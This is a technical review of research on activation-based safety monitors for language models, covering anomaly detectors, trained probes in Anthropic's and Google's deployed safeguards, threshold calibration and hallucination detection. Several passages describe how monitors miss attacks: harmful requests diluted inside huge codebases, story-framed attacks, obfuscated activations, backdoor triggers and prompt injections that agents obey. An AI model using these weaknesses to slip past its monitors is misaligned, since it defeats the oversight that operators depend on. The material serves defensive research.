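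The repair works because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs tend to fall in different clusters. On every model, between two and nine clusters contained half of the unsafe cases, and one to three other clusters contained half of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The rescaling can therefore raise scores in the first group of clusters and lower them in the second, which is close to learning from labels which clusters are dangerous. The test cases came from the same benchmarks as the labels, so the result shows that the detector can adapt to unfamiliar material once someone has identified it. The result does not show how the detector would handle a third harmless topic, or a new kind of attack that landed in a cluster already marked as harmless.

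Fitting the clusters and the list of features requires only safe data, but two other choices weaken the claim that the method needs no bad examples. Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters, the number of features and the settings of the rival methods by AUROC, which requires unsafe cases to calculate. Their safe set also included the models' correct refusals of HarmBench attacks, which can't be collected without a supply of attacks. Including safe material from the same benchmarks makes it harder for a detector to succeed merely by recognising which collection a text came from, but in deployment there will be no such harmless counterparts for new attacks.

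To be useful, the detector therefore needs a modest, continuing supply of labels, though perhaps far fewer than a probe would need. Chen and colleagues advise against using such detectors in place of supervised ones, and point out that an operator who faces many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so miss more attacks. Attackers can also optimise against such detectors to make harmful activations resemble benign ones, as Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*.

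### Changes from layer to layer

The detectors so far examine one layer and need a large reference set. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use every layer and only 200 harmless examples. At the last token of the prompt, they compute the change from each layer to the next:

δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

The change in the residual stream from one layer to the next is the update that the layer adds. The hypothesis is that these updates follow a regular pattern on ordinary prompts and jump when something redirects the model.

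Two hundred examples are far too few for a full covariance matrix in thousands of dimensions, so they split the problem in two. Within a layer they ignore correlations and divide each dimension's deviation by its own standard deviation:

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

Here μₗ and σₗ hold the mean and standard deviation of each dimension, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. This gives one number per layer, or 32 for Llama-3-8B. They put these numbers on a common scale and apply the full Mahalanobis distance to them. The covariance matrix of these 32 numbers has only 528 distinct entries. They stabilise it with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix by an amount calculated from the data, so they don't have to choose λ.

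To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each harmless example in turn, refit the covariance of the layer scores to the other 199, and score the one left out. They place the threshold so that 10% of these scores exceed it. In the jailbreak tests, the actual false positive rate was higher, between 13% and 22%, which they attribute to the small number of examples.

On Llama-3-8B, the detector flagged 92% of prompts that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, 65.5% of those with a machine-generated gibberish suffix and 62% of those with a milder role-play framing. It also flagged 13% of harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged at least 99% of each type of attack, but also 22% of harmless prompts. At these rates, a million harmless requests would produce 130,000 to 220,000 false alarms. The detector adds less than 0.1% to the running time, so it could serve as a first filter,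 but a second check would have to examine a large share of all traffic.

Harmful requests without a jailbreak were harder to detect. On Llama-3-8B, the detector flagged 27% of them, with an AUROC of 0.647. A supervised detector that used the same model's internals and was trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.986. The internals therefore contained the information, but harmful content alone did not make the updates look very unusual. On Qwen2.5-14B, the unsupervised detector flagged 92% of these requests. Min and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents harmful content more distinctly, but they compared too few models to confirm this.

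The method did well on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. Min and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and task on each of four models. With the detector in place, the planted behaviour got through in an average of 0.7% to 9.4% of triggered cases, depending on the model. The two highest averages, for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, each included one backdoored version that misbehaved even without its trigger, so its normal and triggered activations were nearly the same. False alarm rates on ordinary inputs ranged from 12.5% to 15.7%.

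The reference set has to resemble the inputs the detector will monitor. Min and colleagues first calibrated their detector on general instructions, but this calibration did not carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code, so they had to recalibrate with examples from each setting. The recalibrated detector flagged every prompt injection written in ordinary prose, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. It was less reliable at detecting malicious code inserted among other code, catching 43% of it on Llama-3-8B.

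This detector needs only harmless examples, but its signal was chosen using labelled attacks too. On Llama-3-8B, Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals by how well each separated triggered prompts from clean ones, and the layer-to-layer change separated them best.

### Embeddings from separate encoders

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly and colleagues define jailbreaks as out-of-distribution. They pass each text through three separate encoders, smaller models that turn a text into a vector representing its meaning, instead of using the activations of the model they protect. An operator can therefore use the detector without access to the protected model's internals, but must run the encoders.

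For each encoder, the detector computes four numbers that compare a new text with the reference set. For the first two, it draws a ball around each reference text, just large enough to contain that text's k nearest neighbours in the reference set, and records whether any ball contains the new text and how many do. For the other two, it draws a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the texts being tested, and records whether any reference texts fall inside and what share of them do. Across the encoders, this gives 12 numbers per text. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to the same 12 numbers for harmless prompts, then gives the anomaly score.

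With about 40,000 harmless prompts as reference data, the one-class SVM version had an AUROC of 0.994 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. Its reported false positive rate at 95% recall was 2.0%, while the lowest rate among the guard models and moderation services was 51.7%.

The reported rates seem to be the share of harmful texts that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of harmless ones, which does not quite match their description. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 harmless texts, the rate was 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but not a whole number out of 250. In another, with 600 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, it was 22.17%, or 133 out of 600. Lower is better on either reading, so comparisons between detectors still hold.

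A more serious doubt is that the detector may have separated texts by source rather than by harmfulness. In most tests the harmful cases came from a benchmark and the harmless ones from Ganguly and colleagues' own collection of prompts. On OffensEval, the detector had to tell offensive tweets from harmless instructions to a chatbot, which it could do by recognising tweets. Ganguly and colleagues did not use OffensEval's inoffensive tweets as the harmless cases, which would have been a direct test.

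The results give this explanation some support. The one-class SVM version had error rates of 2% to 4% on three collections of tweets. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where the harmful texts are questions and requests much like those people send to chatbots, the error rates of the two versions ranged from 78% to 88% and the AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. AdvBench is an exception, because its harmful requests are also plainly worded but the AUROC was about 0.96. The same explanation could apply to the near-constant AUROC across 14 languages. The harmless cases did not come from the multilingual benchmarks, so a detector that mostly responded to the source of a text would perform about equally well in every language.

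Two tests used harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake and toxic prompts, both from OR-Bench. With some of the harmless prompts as the reference set, the detector's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93 and its error rate was 22% to 25%. Since both kinds of prompt came from the same source, the detector is picking up more than the source of a text. Four of the five guard models tested did worse, with error rates of 27% to 89%, but one version of LlamaGuard had an error rate of 15%.

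The other test used pairs of chatbot responses, one of which human raters had preferred. When the preferred responses were treated as normal, the detector had an AUROC of about 0.5, and no method did better than chance. This is limited evidence against the detector because the labels do not cleanly separate harmless text from harmful text. The two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words, and many of the preferred ones contain profanity.

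Ganguly and colleagues also tried the plain Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings. Its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.25 on BeaverTails, so harmful requests usually lay closer to the centre of the harmless data than harmless prompts did. This may be because short, plainly worded requests are more typical than longer, more varied ones, whatever they ask for.

The strong results also depend on the other texts in the test batch, which affect two of the four numbers. When a batch contains many similar harmful texts, each has close neighbours, so its ball is small and unlikely to contain a reference text, which marks it as anomalous. A lone attack among ordinary requests would have more distant neighbours and a larger ball. When Ganguly and colleagues left out the two batch-dependent numbers, the error rate on four benchmarks rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. A service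 that screens requests one at a time would have to use this weaker version or find a suitable batch to compare each request with.

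## Trained probes for jailbreaks and harmful requests

In Chen and colleagues' tests, a linear probe trained on labelled examples found far more unsafe cases than the detectors fitted only to safe examples. A probe's advantage comes from its labels, so it depends on new attacks resembling the labelled ones. Anthropic and Google have built probes into the safeguards around their chatbots.

### Fitting the weights

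A linear probe's weights w and constant b give each activation a number z = w · a + b, called the logit, which σ turns into a probability p. Training starts from activations with labels y, where 1 means harmful and 0 means harmless, and adjusts w and b to reduce the average cross-entropy loss:

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The loss on a harmful example is about 0.1 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probe gives it 0.1. Each training step changes w in proportion to (y − p)a and leaves the language model unchanged. A harmful example with too low a score moves w toward its activation, and a harmless example with too high a score moves w away from its activation. After many steps, w points in a direction that separates the two groups.

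Activations have thousands of dimensions, so many different directions may separate a few thousand training examples perfectly. Some of these directions track harm, and others track other differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as length or phrasing. The loss is equally low for all of them. Builders usually add a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from relying on small accidental differences but not on large ones.

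### From token scores to one decision

A probe can compute a logit at every token, while an operator needs one decision per request. The simplest way to combine the logits is to average them. Other options are to use only the last token, to take the highest logit, or to average over a short moving window and take the highest window. An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves:

f = Σₜ exp(q · aₜ)(v · aₜ) / Σₜ exp(q · aₜ)

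The learned vector q determines how heavily a token counts, and the learned vector v determines the score it contributes.

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling across tokens on high-stakes conversations. Attention, the plain mean, and an average that gives more weight to high-scoring tokens did best, while using only the last token did consistently badly. The researchers suggest that the stakes of a conversation depend on nearly all of its text. Taking the maximum came close to the best methods only on a medical dataset, where a few specific words may determine the stakes. No pooling method suits every target, since a harmful request in a long document may occupy only a few dozen tokens.

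### Anthropic's streaming probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system has to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it, so its probe must produce a usable score at every token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges.

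This mismatch causes trouble when two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe toward a probability of 0.5 on text that is plainly harmless. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They first averaged the logits over a sliding window of M = 16 tokens:

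z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 16 and the other fifteen in the window have logits of −2, the average is about −0.9, which still counts as harmless. Sixteen consecutive tokens at 3 give an average of 3. Averaging over the window therefore dampens isolated spikes, so a high score usually requires high logits across many tokens.

They then weighted the loss at each position by how harmful the probe judged that position to be:

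L = Σₜ ωₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with ωₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss from above, both sums start at the first full window, and the temperature τ was 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has a smoothed logit of −4 in its opening and 3 at a later position. The later position gets 99.9% of the weight, so treating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the position that looks most harmful, which suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. In use, the probe replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

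Cunningham and colleagues trained this probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people Anthropic recruited to attack the system. None of these red-teamers' exchanges were in the training data. They compared the probe with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text of the exchange. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers, or left out either the window or the weighting, missed more attacks.

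The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Setting all the thresholds on WildChat gives the detectors the same false positive rate on general conversation, but a biologist's questions are closer to the forbidden topics than most of that traffic. Two detectors with the same overall rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they wrongly flag particular groups of users.

Like other detectors that reuse activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

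The probe and the external classifiers also tended to make different mistakes. The probe and the larger classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two external classifiers did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and fewer than averaging the logits of the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the test set, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

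The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two stages. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then rests on a combined logit:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Anthropic ran this system in the background on live traffic during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Even if every flag had been a mistake, the false positive rate would have been about 0.05%, far below the rates in most published tests of anomaly detectors.

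With the probe, Anthropic needed about a fortieth of the computation it used when one external classifier examined every exchange, and about an eighth of that used by an earlier two-stage system whose first stage was a small language model. The earlier system refused slightly less traffic (0.036%), so the probe saved computation but did not reduce refusals.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one attack that Cunningham and colleagues class as high-risk, meaning that it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The rate was 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the earlier two-stage system. The difference could easily be chance, because at the earlier rate red-teamers would have been expected to find only 1.7 such attacks in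 the same number of attempts. But the result suggests that the large reduction in computation did not seriously weaken the defence. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences.

Anthropic has since used the same design to guard against cyberattacks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, use a probe to screen all traffic and a trained language model to examine the conversations the probe flags.

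### Long inputs and Google's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes run on Gemini 2.5 Flash and classify only user prompts, not the model's responses. They were trained on short prompts. In the hardest test, a harmful request sat before, after or between large codebases, in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of these requests, and an attention probe missed 88%.

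Both failures come from dilution, which also affects perplexity filters. Suppose a probe scores each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request at 10 and each ordinary token at −2. If the prompt contains the request and 50 ordinary tokens, the mean score is 4. If 900,000 tokens of code surround the request instead, the mean is almost exactly −2. An attention probe that gives each harmful token 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one does better but still fails. The request receives 150,000 units of weight and the code 900,000, so the score is about −0.3.

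Taking a maximum removes the dilution. Google's MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, giving a vector yₜ, and then applies several learned scoring vectors vₕ, called heads:

f = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

Each head contributes its highest score anywhere in the prompt, so adding harmless text cannot lower the total but can raise it, because every extra token is another chance for a high score. If a probe had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm in each separate 10-token stretch, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would have about a 9% chance of setting it off.

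Google's preferred design is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest window:

sₜ = (αₜ₋₉uₜ₋₉ + … + αₜuₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ), f = maxₜ sₜ

Here uₜ is the score of token t and αₜ is its attention weight. A single odd token now has to outweigh its neighbours to produce a high score. A longer prompt doesn't dilute the score of a request that fills a whole window.

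The table shows error rates in percent for several of these designs. "Public jailbreaks" are known jailbreak techniques applied to harmful cyber requests, and "story attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as narratives. None of the probes were trained on either kind.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Public jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
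| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 7.6 | 38.5 |
| Windowed attention (preferred) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.8 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

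AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax without anyone suggesting them. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory.

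The new pooling methods fixed a failure that Google had already identified. They helped much less with the story attacks, and the preferred probe missed 42% of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many when asked directly whether a prompt was an attack. Google also reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

When setting thresholds, the Google team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a miss. At its threshold, the preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks.

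Google therefore also tested combining the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's score alone determines the result when it is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the prompts in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than using either one alone, though the error bars are wide. Unlike in Anthropic's system, the language model does not check the probe's most confident classifications, so a confident false alarm goes uncorrected.

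The Google team says these findings "informed" the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. This does not necessarily mean that Google deployed the preferred design. The error rates in the table come from test sets, not live traffic.

### What probes learn from narrow data

The story attacks raise the question of what a successful probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activation of each prompt's final token. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from a single collection of harmful questions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections for all seven models tested.

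Accuracy dropped on unfamiliar datasets, by 15 to 99 percentage points according to Wang and colleagues' summary. In their detailed results, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of harmless instructions, where the classifiers flagged 5% to 21% of prompts as harmful. It fell by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. The classifiers caught at most 43% of those requests, and in one case none of them.

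One classifier on Gemma 3 27B flagged 21% of Dolly's harmless prompts but only 16.5% of HarmBench's harmful ones. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this. If the classifier had ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, no threshold would have made it flag a larger share of the harmless ones, so it must have been responding to something other than harm.

Wang and colleagues ran several tests to find out what that was. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same data. Most scored above 95% on familiar collections. This shows that vocabulary alone was enough to solve the task, but not that the activation classifiers relied on it.

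In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the prompts in a different form, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. Only the form differed between the two harmless sets, so it must have caused most of the false alarms.

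Violent words also caused false alarms. The classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest that contain such words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Yet three of the models, when asked directly whether prompts were safe, classified at least 96% correctly in each of four collections. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the classifiers relied on something else in the activations.

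Wang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that probes can learn superficial patterns when the harmful and harmless training prompts also differ in style. This is narrower than their conclusion that learning such patterns is inherent to probing. Each classifier was trained on at most 500 harmless prompts from one collection and 500 harmful prompts from another. The collections differed in both style and harm, and nothing in the data indicated which difference mattered. Changing the layer or the type of classifier had little effect, as one would expect if the training examples caused the problem.

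Broader training data seems to help. McKenzie and colleagues removed synthetic training examples whose labels were obvious from single words, and varied the tone, length and language of the rest. Their best probe then had an average AUROC above 0.95 on the development portions of datasets it had not trained on. The probe improved significantly when they added as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would run. Similarly, Google's training data included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, which makes vocabulary a less reliable sign of an attack.

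*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) responds to these doubts by changing what the model computes before the probe reads it. The method appends a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then removes the instruction from the model's working memory, so the answer the user receives does not change.

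David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested the idea on three open models and 13 collections of prompts. They held out one collection at a time, training the probe on the others and testing it on that one. This imitates a new attack better than a random split does, and it gives the probe many more styles to learn from than Wang and colleagues did. Across the nine collections that contained malicious prompts, the instruction improved AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and collection. The average gains were 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B. The gains were largest where the probe had done badly without it. With Llama on HarmBench, for example, AUROC rose from 81% to 91%.

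Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, improved the ranking about as much as naming the real categories. On Llama, adding an unrelated fact about the ocean did not improve it. David and Fomin infer that preparing to classify makes the model arrange its activations in a way that carries over between prompt collections. On Gemma, the directions that separated malicious from harmless prompts differed between collections, and the classification instruction brought them closer together.

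This improves generalisation but does not settle Wang and colleagues' objection. Because the labels are meaningless, attack-related words in the instruction cannot have produced the gain. But the instruction is still a pattern of phrasing, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harm itself. They also stress that the gain is in ranking, not calibration, so an operator would still have to find a threshold that works.

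### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined that last step. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections against models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The monitors used the activations of a Qwen2.5 7B agent, taken just after it read the attacker's text, to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times because the same agent may follow the planted instructions in some attempts but not others.

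A secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. Gao set its threshold in advance for a false alarm rate of 5% per case, and it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The primary monitor, which used only the last token, detected 2 of the 38. A monitor with no access to activations also detected 2, so the failure was not specific to probes.

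Part of the explanation is that the AUROC and the threshold describe different things. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the false alarm budget applies to whole cases of up to ten. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts exceeds the threshold. If each safe attempt has a chance p of doing so, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

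1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten attempts and 64% over twenty. Keeping it to 5% over ten attempts would require a false alarm rate of only about 0.5% per attempt. Real attempts at the same task are not independent, so the true chance is usually lower than the formula gives, but an operator can't work it out from the rate for single attempts. The threshold has to be above the highest of several safe scores in nearly every case, and in this test no attempt that obeyed the attacker scored that high.

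The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that checks a conversation repeatedly, including one that scores each token of an answer. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how many whole exchanges their system flagged.

The number of normal cases available for setting the threshold imposes another limit. Suppose an operator uses the highest score among m independent normal cases as the threshold. The true false alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases happen to fall within the lowest-scoring 95% of normal traffic, and the chance of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the operator needs

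0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, which gives m ≥ 59

By the same reasoning, a 10% threshold requires 29 cases, a 1% threshold 299 and a 0.1% threshold about 3,000. Half the alarms in the opening example would be real at a false alarm rate of one in 11,000, which would require about 33,000 cases. These are minimums for guaranteeing the false alarm rate, and they don't measure how many attacks the detector would catch.

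Gao met this limit in another test, where a monitor predicted whether an agent operating customer-management software would fail its task. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but only 23 independent normal cases were available, too few to certify even a 10% threshold. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold. Without one, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so the absence of false alarms would not show that it was accurate.

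Even with enough cases, the guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the calibration cases. On AgentDojo, Gao had 100 normal cases, and the 10% threshold should have kept the false alarm rate below about 9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the primary activation monitor and 20.0% for a monitor combining text with activations. Gao calculates that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if calibration and test cases came from the same population. The two sets contained different tasks, and the scores of safe attempts evidently differed too.

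These results come from a small model and few cases. Missing all 38 cases is compatible with a true recall of up to about 8%, and the AgentDojo test fell short of the 40-case minimum Gao had set in advance. Gao does not claim that activation monitors always fail. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised recall at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%.

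A further experiment, on predicting whether a model would refuse a request, suggests that builders should train probes for the threshold they intend to use. Gao trained one probe to rank well only at false positive rates up to 10%. This lowered overall AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it raised recall from 78% to 81% and lowered the false positive rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao designed this experiment after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% threshold reduced recall.

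### Thresholds left unchanged after a model update

A probe's threshold can stop working well when the model changes, even if the traffic stays the same. The probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and a new version may represent the same prompts slightly differently. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (November 2026), Shire and Kim measured the effect of replacing the model while keeping the old probe and threshold.

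They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the unchanged probe to the next version of the model. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models, testing two of the updates on a second dataset. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral 7B to the version trained to follow instructions, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, fell by less than 0.006, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

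A shift in the scores explains how both can happen. Suppose harmless prompts have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the update raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the same threshold flags

1 − Φ((2.33 − 1) / 1.2) ≈ 13%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the scores of harmful prompts shift and stretch in the same way, every case keeps its place in the ranking and AUROC does not change at all. Shire and Kim checked this explanation on 63 comparisons that included other layers. The change in mean and standard deviation predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of them. The change in mean alone did so in 73%.

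The shift can also go the other way. When Mistral 7B Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false positive rate fell to about an eighteenth of its previous value, and recall fell from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous because users complain about false alarms, but nobody may notice when a detector flags too little.

It is less clear how often such failures would happen in practice. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first part of the study, but nearly all of those involved replacing a base model with its instruction-following version, a bigger change than a routine update. The second part covered updates between instruction-following versions and successive stages of training. The rate at least doubled in two of its nine comparisons and at least halved in one. It barely changed across four later training stages of two open models.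 The two parts also used different data and prompt formats, so the kind of update may not be the only reason for the difference in results.

An operator can detect the problem without labelled attacks by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold and scoring them again with the new model. In the first part of the study, Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of these scores, across many layers. This check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A check based on a drop in AUROC flagged 2% of the cases with such a change.

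Choosing a new threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target, on average, in all nine comparisons of the first part. The new threshold did not make the probe better at finding attacks. After the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 79% of harmful prompts with the old threshold, up from 40%, but only because it was flagging so many prompts of all kinds. With the new threshold, it caught 35%. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic that the detector will receive, so a trained probe needs a good reference set of normal examples too.

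## Detecting hallucinations from hidden states

An anomaly detector can catch a hallucination only if the model is in an unusual state when it produces one, and hallucinations may often occur in ordinary states. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training text can repeat it as it would a fact, with ordinary token probabilities and activations. Other hallucinations come from gaps in what the model learned, which leave many answers about equally plausible. A model asked for the birth year of an obscure painter may answer 1871 in one attempt, 1884 in the next and 1869 in a third.

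*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses the term confabulation for such arbitrary answers, which depend on accidents such as the random seed. Repeating the question can reveal a confabulation because the answers may disagree, but it can't reveal a consistent error, which stays the same each time. To catch a consistent error, a detector needs some other trace in the activations, such as information that contradicts the answer. There may be no such trace if the model never learned that information.

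Benchmarks also define hallucination differently. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (agreement with a source in the prompt). A summary that adds a correct date missing from the article is factual but unfaithful, so we shouldn't expect a detector that looks for signs of falsehood to flag it.

### Classifying statements as true or false

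Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, proposed one of the first hallucination detectors based on activations, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations). They built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took a table of facts and made false sentences by replacing a value with one from another row, so that the atomic number of hydrogen became 34. They then ran each sentence through a language model and trained a small neural network to predict from one layer's activations whether the sentence was true.

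SAPLMA is a probe with three hidden layers, trained on sentences labelled true or false. To check that it was not just learning particular topics, Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Half of the sentences were false, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With OPT-6.7B, an open model from 2022, the probe averaged 71% on the best of five layers, ranging from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. With Llama 2 7B, its best average was 83%. OPT itself was only 54% accurate when shown a few labelled examples and asked to judge the sentences, so its activations contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

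In this test, though, the model only read the sentences, and reading a false sentence about hydrogen is not hallucinating. The false sentences also came from a simple substitution rule. Azaria and Mitchell also report good performance on a set of model-generated sentences, half of them false. Later work raised doubts about what the classifier had learned. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) cites experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. A classifier that tracked truth would have reversed its answer for each negated sentence.

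### Disagreement between sampled answers

Confabulations offer a signal that requires no true or false labels. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. The method samples several answers and groups them, placing two answers together if each implies the other. As Li and colleagues set it out, the score is

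SE = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer falls in group i. If ten sampled answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings it is log 2, or about 0.69, and if all ten differ it is log 10, or about 2.3. A misconception that the model repeats ten times also scores 0, exactly like a fact.

The score needs no labels, but the alarm threshold usually does. Li and colleagues treat the problem as out-of-distribution detection, with questions that the model answers correctly as the reference set. They compare a new question's score t with the scores sᵢ of n reference questions:

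q = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ t) / (1 + n)

If 9 of 999 reference questions score at least as high as the new one, q is 10/1,000, or 1%. The detector calculates q separately for several uncertainty scores and combines the results to limit the overall false positive rate. With four scores and a limit of 10%, it raises an alarm if any one q is at most about 1.2%, any two are at most 2.4%, any three are at most 3.6%, or all four are at most 4.8%. In the paper's tests, the combination performed consistently across four families of models and two collections of questions, while individual scores varied widely in performance.

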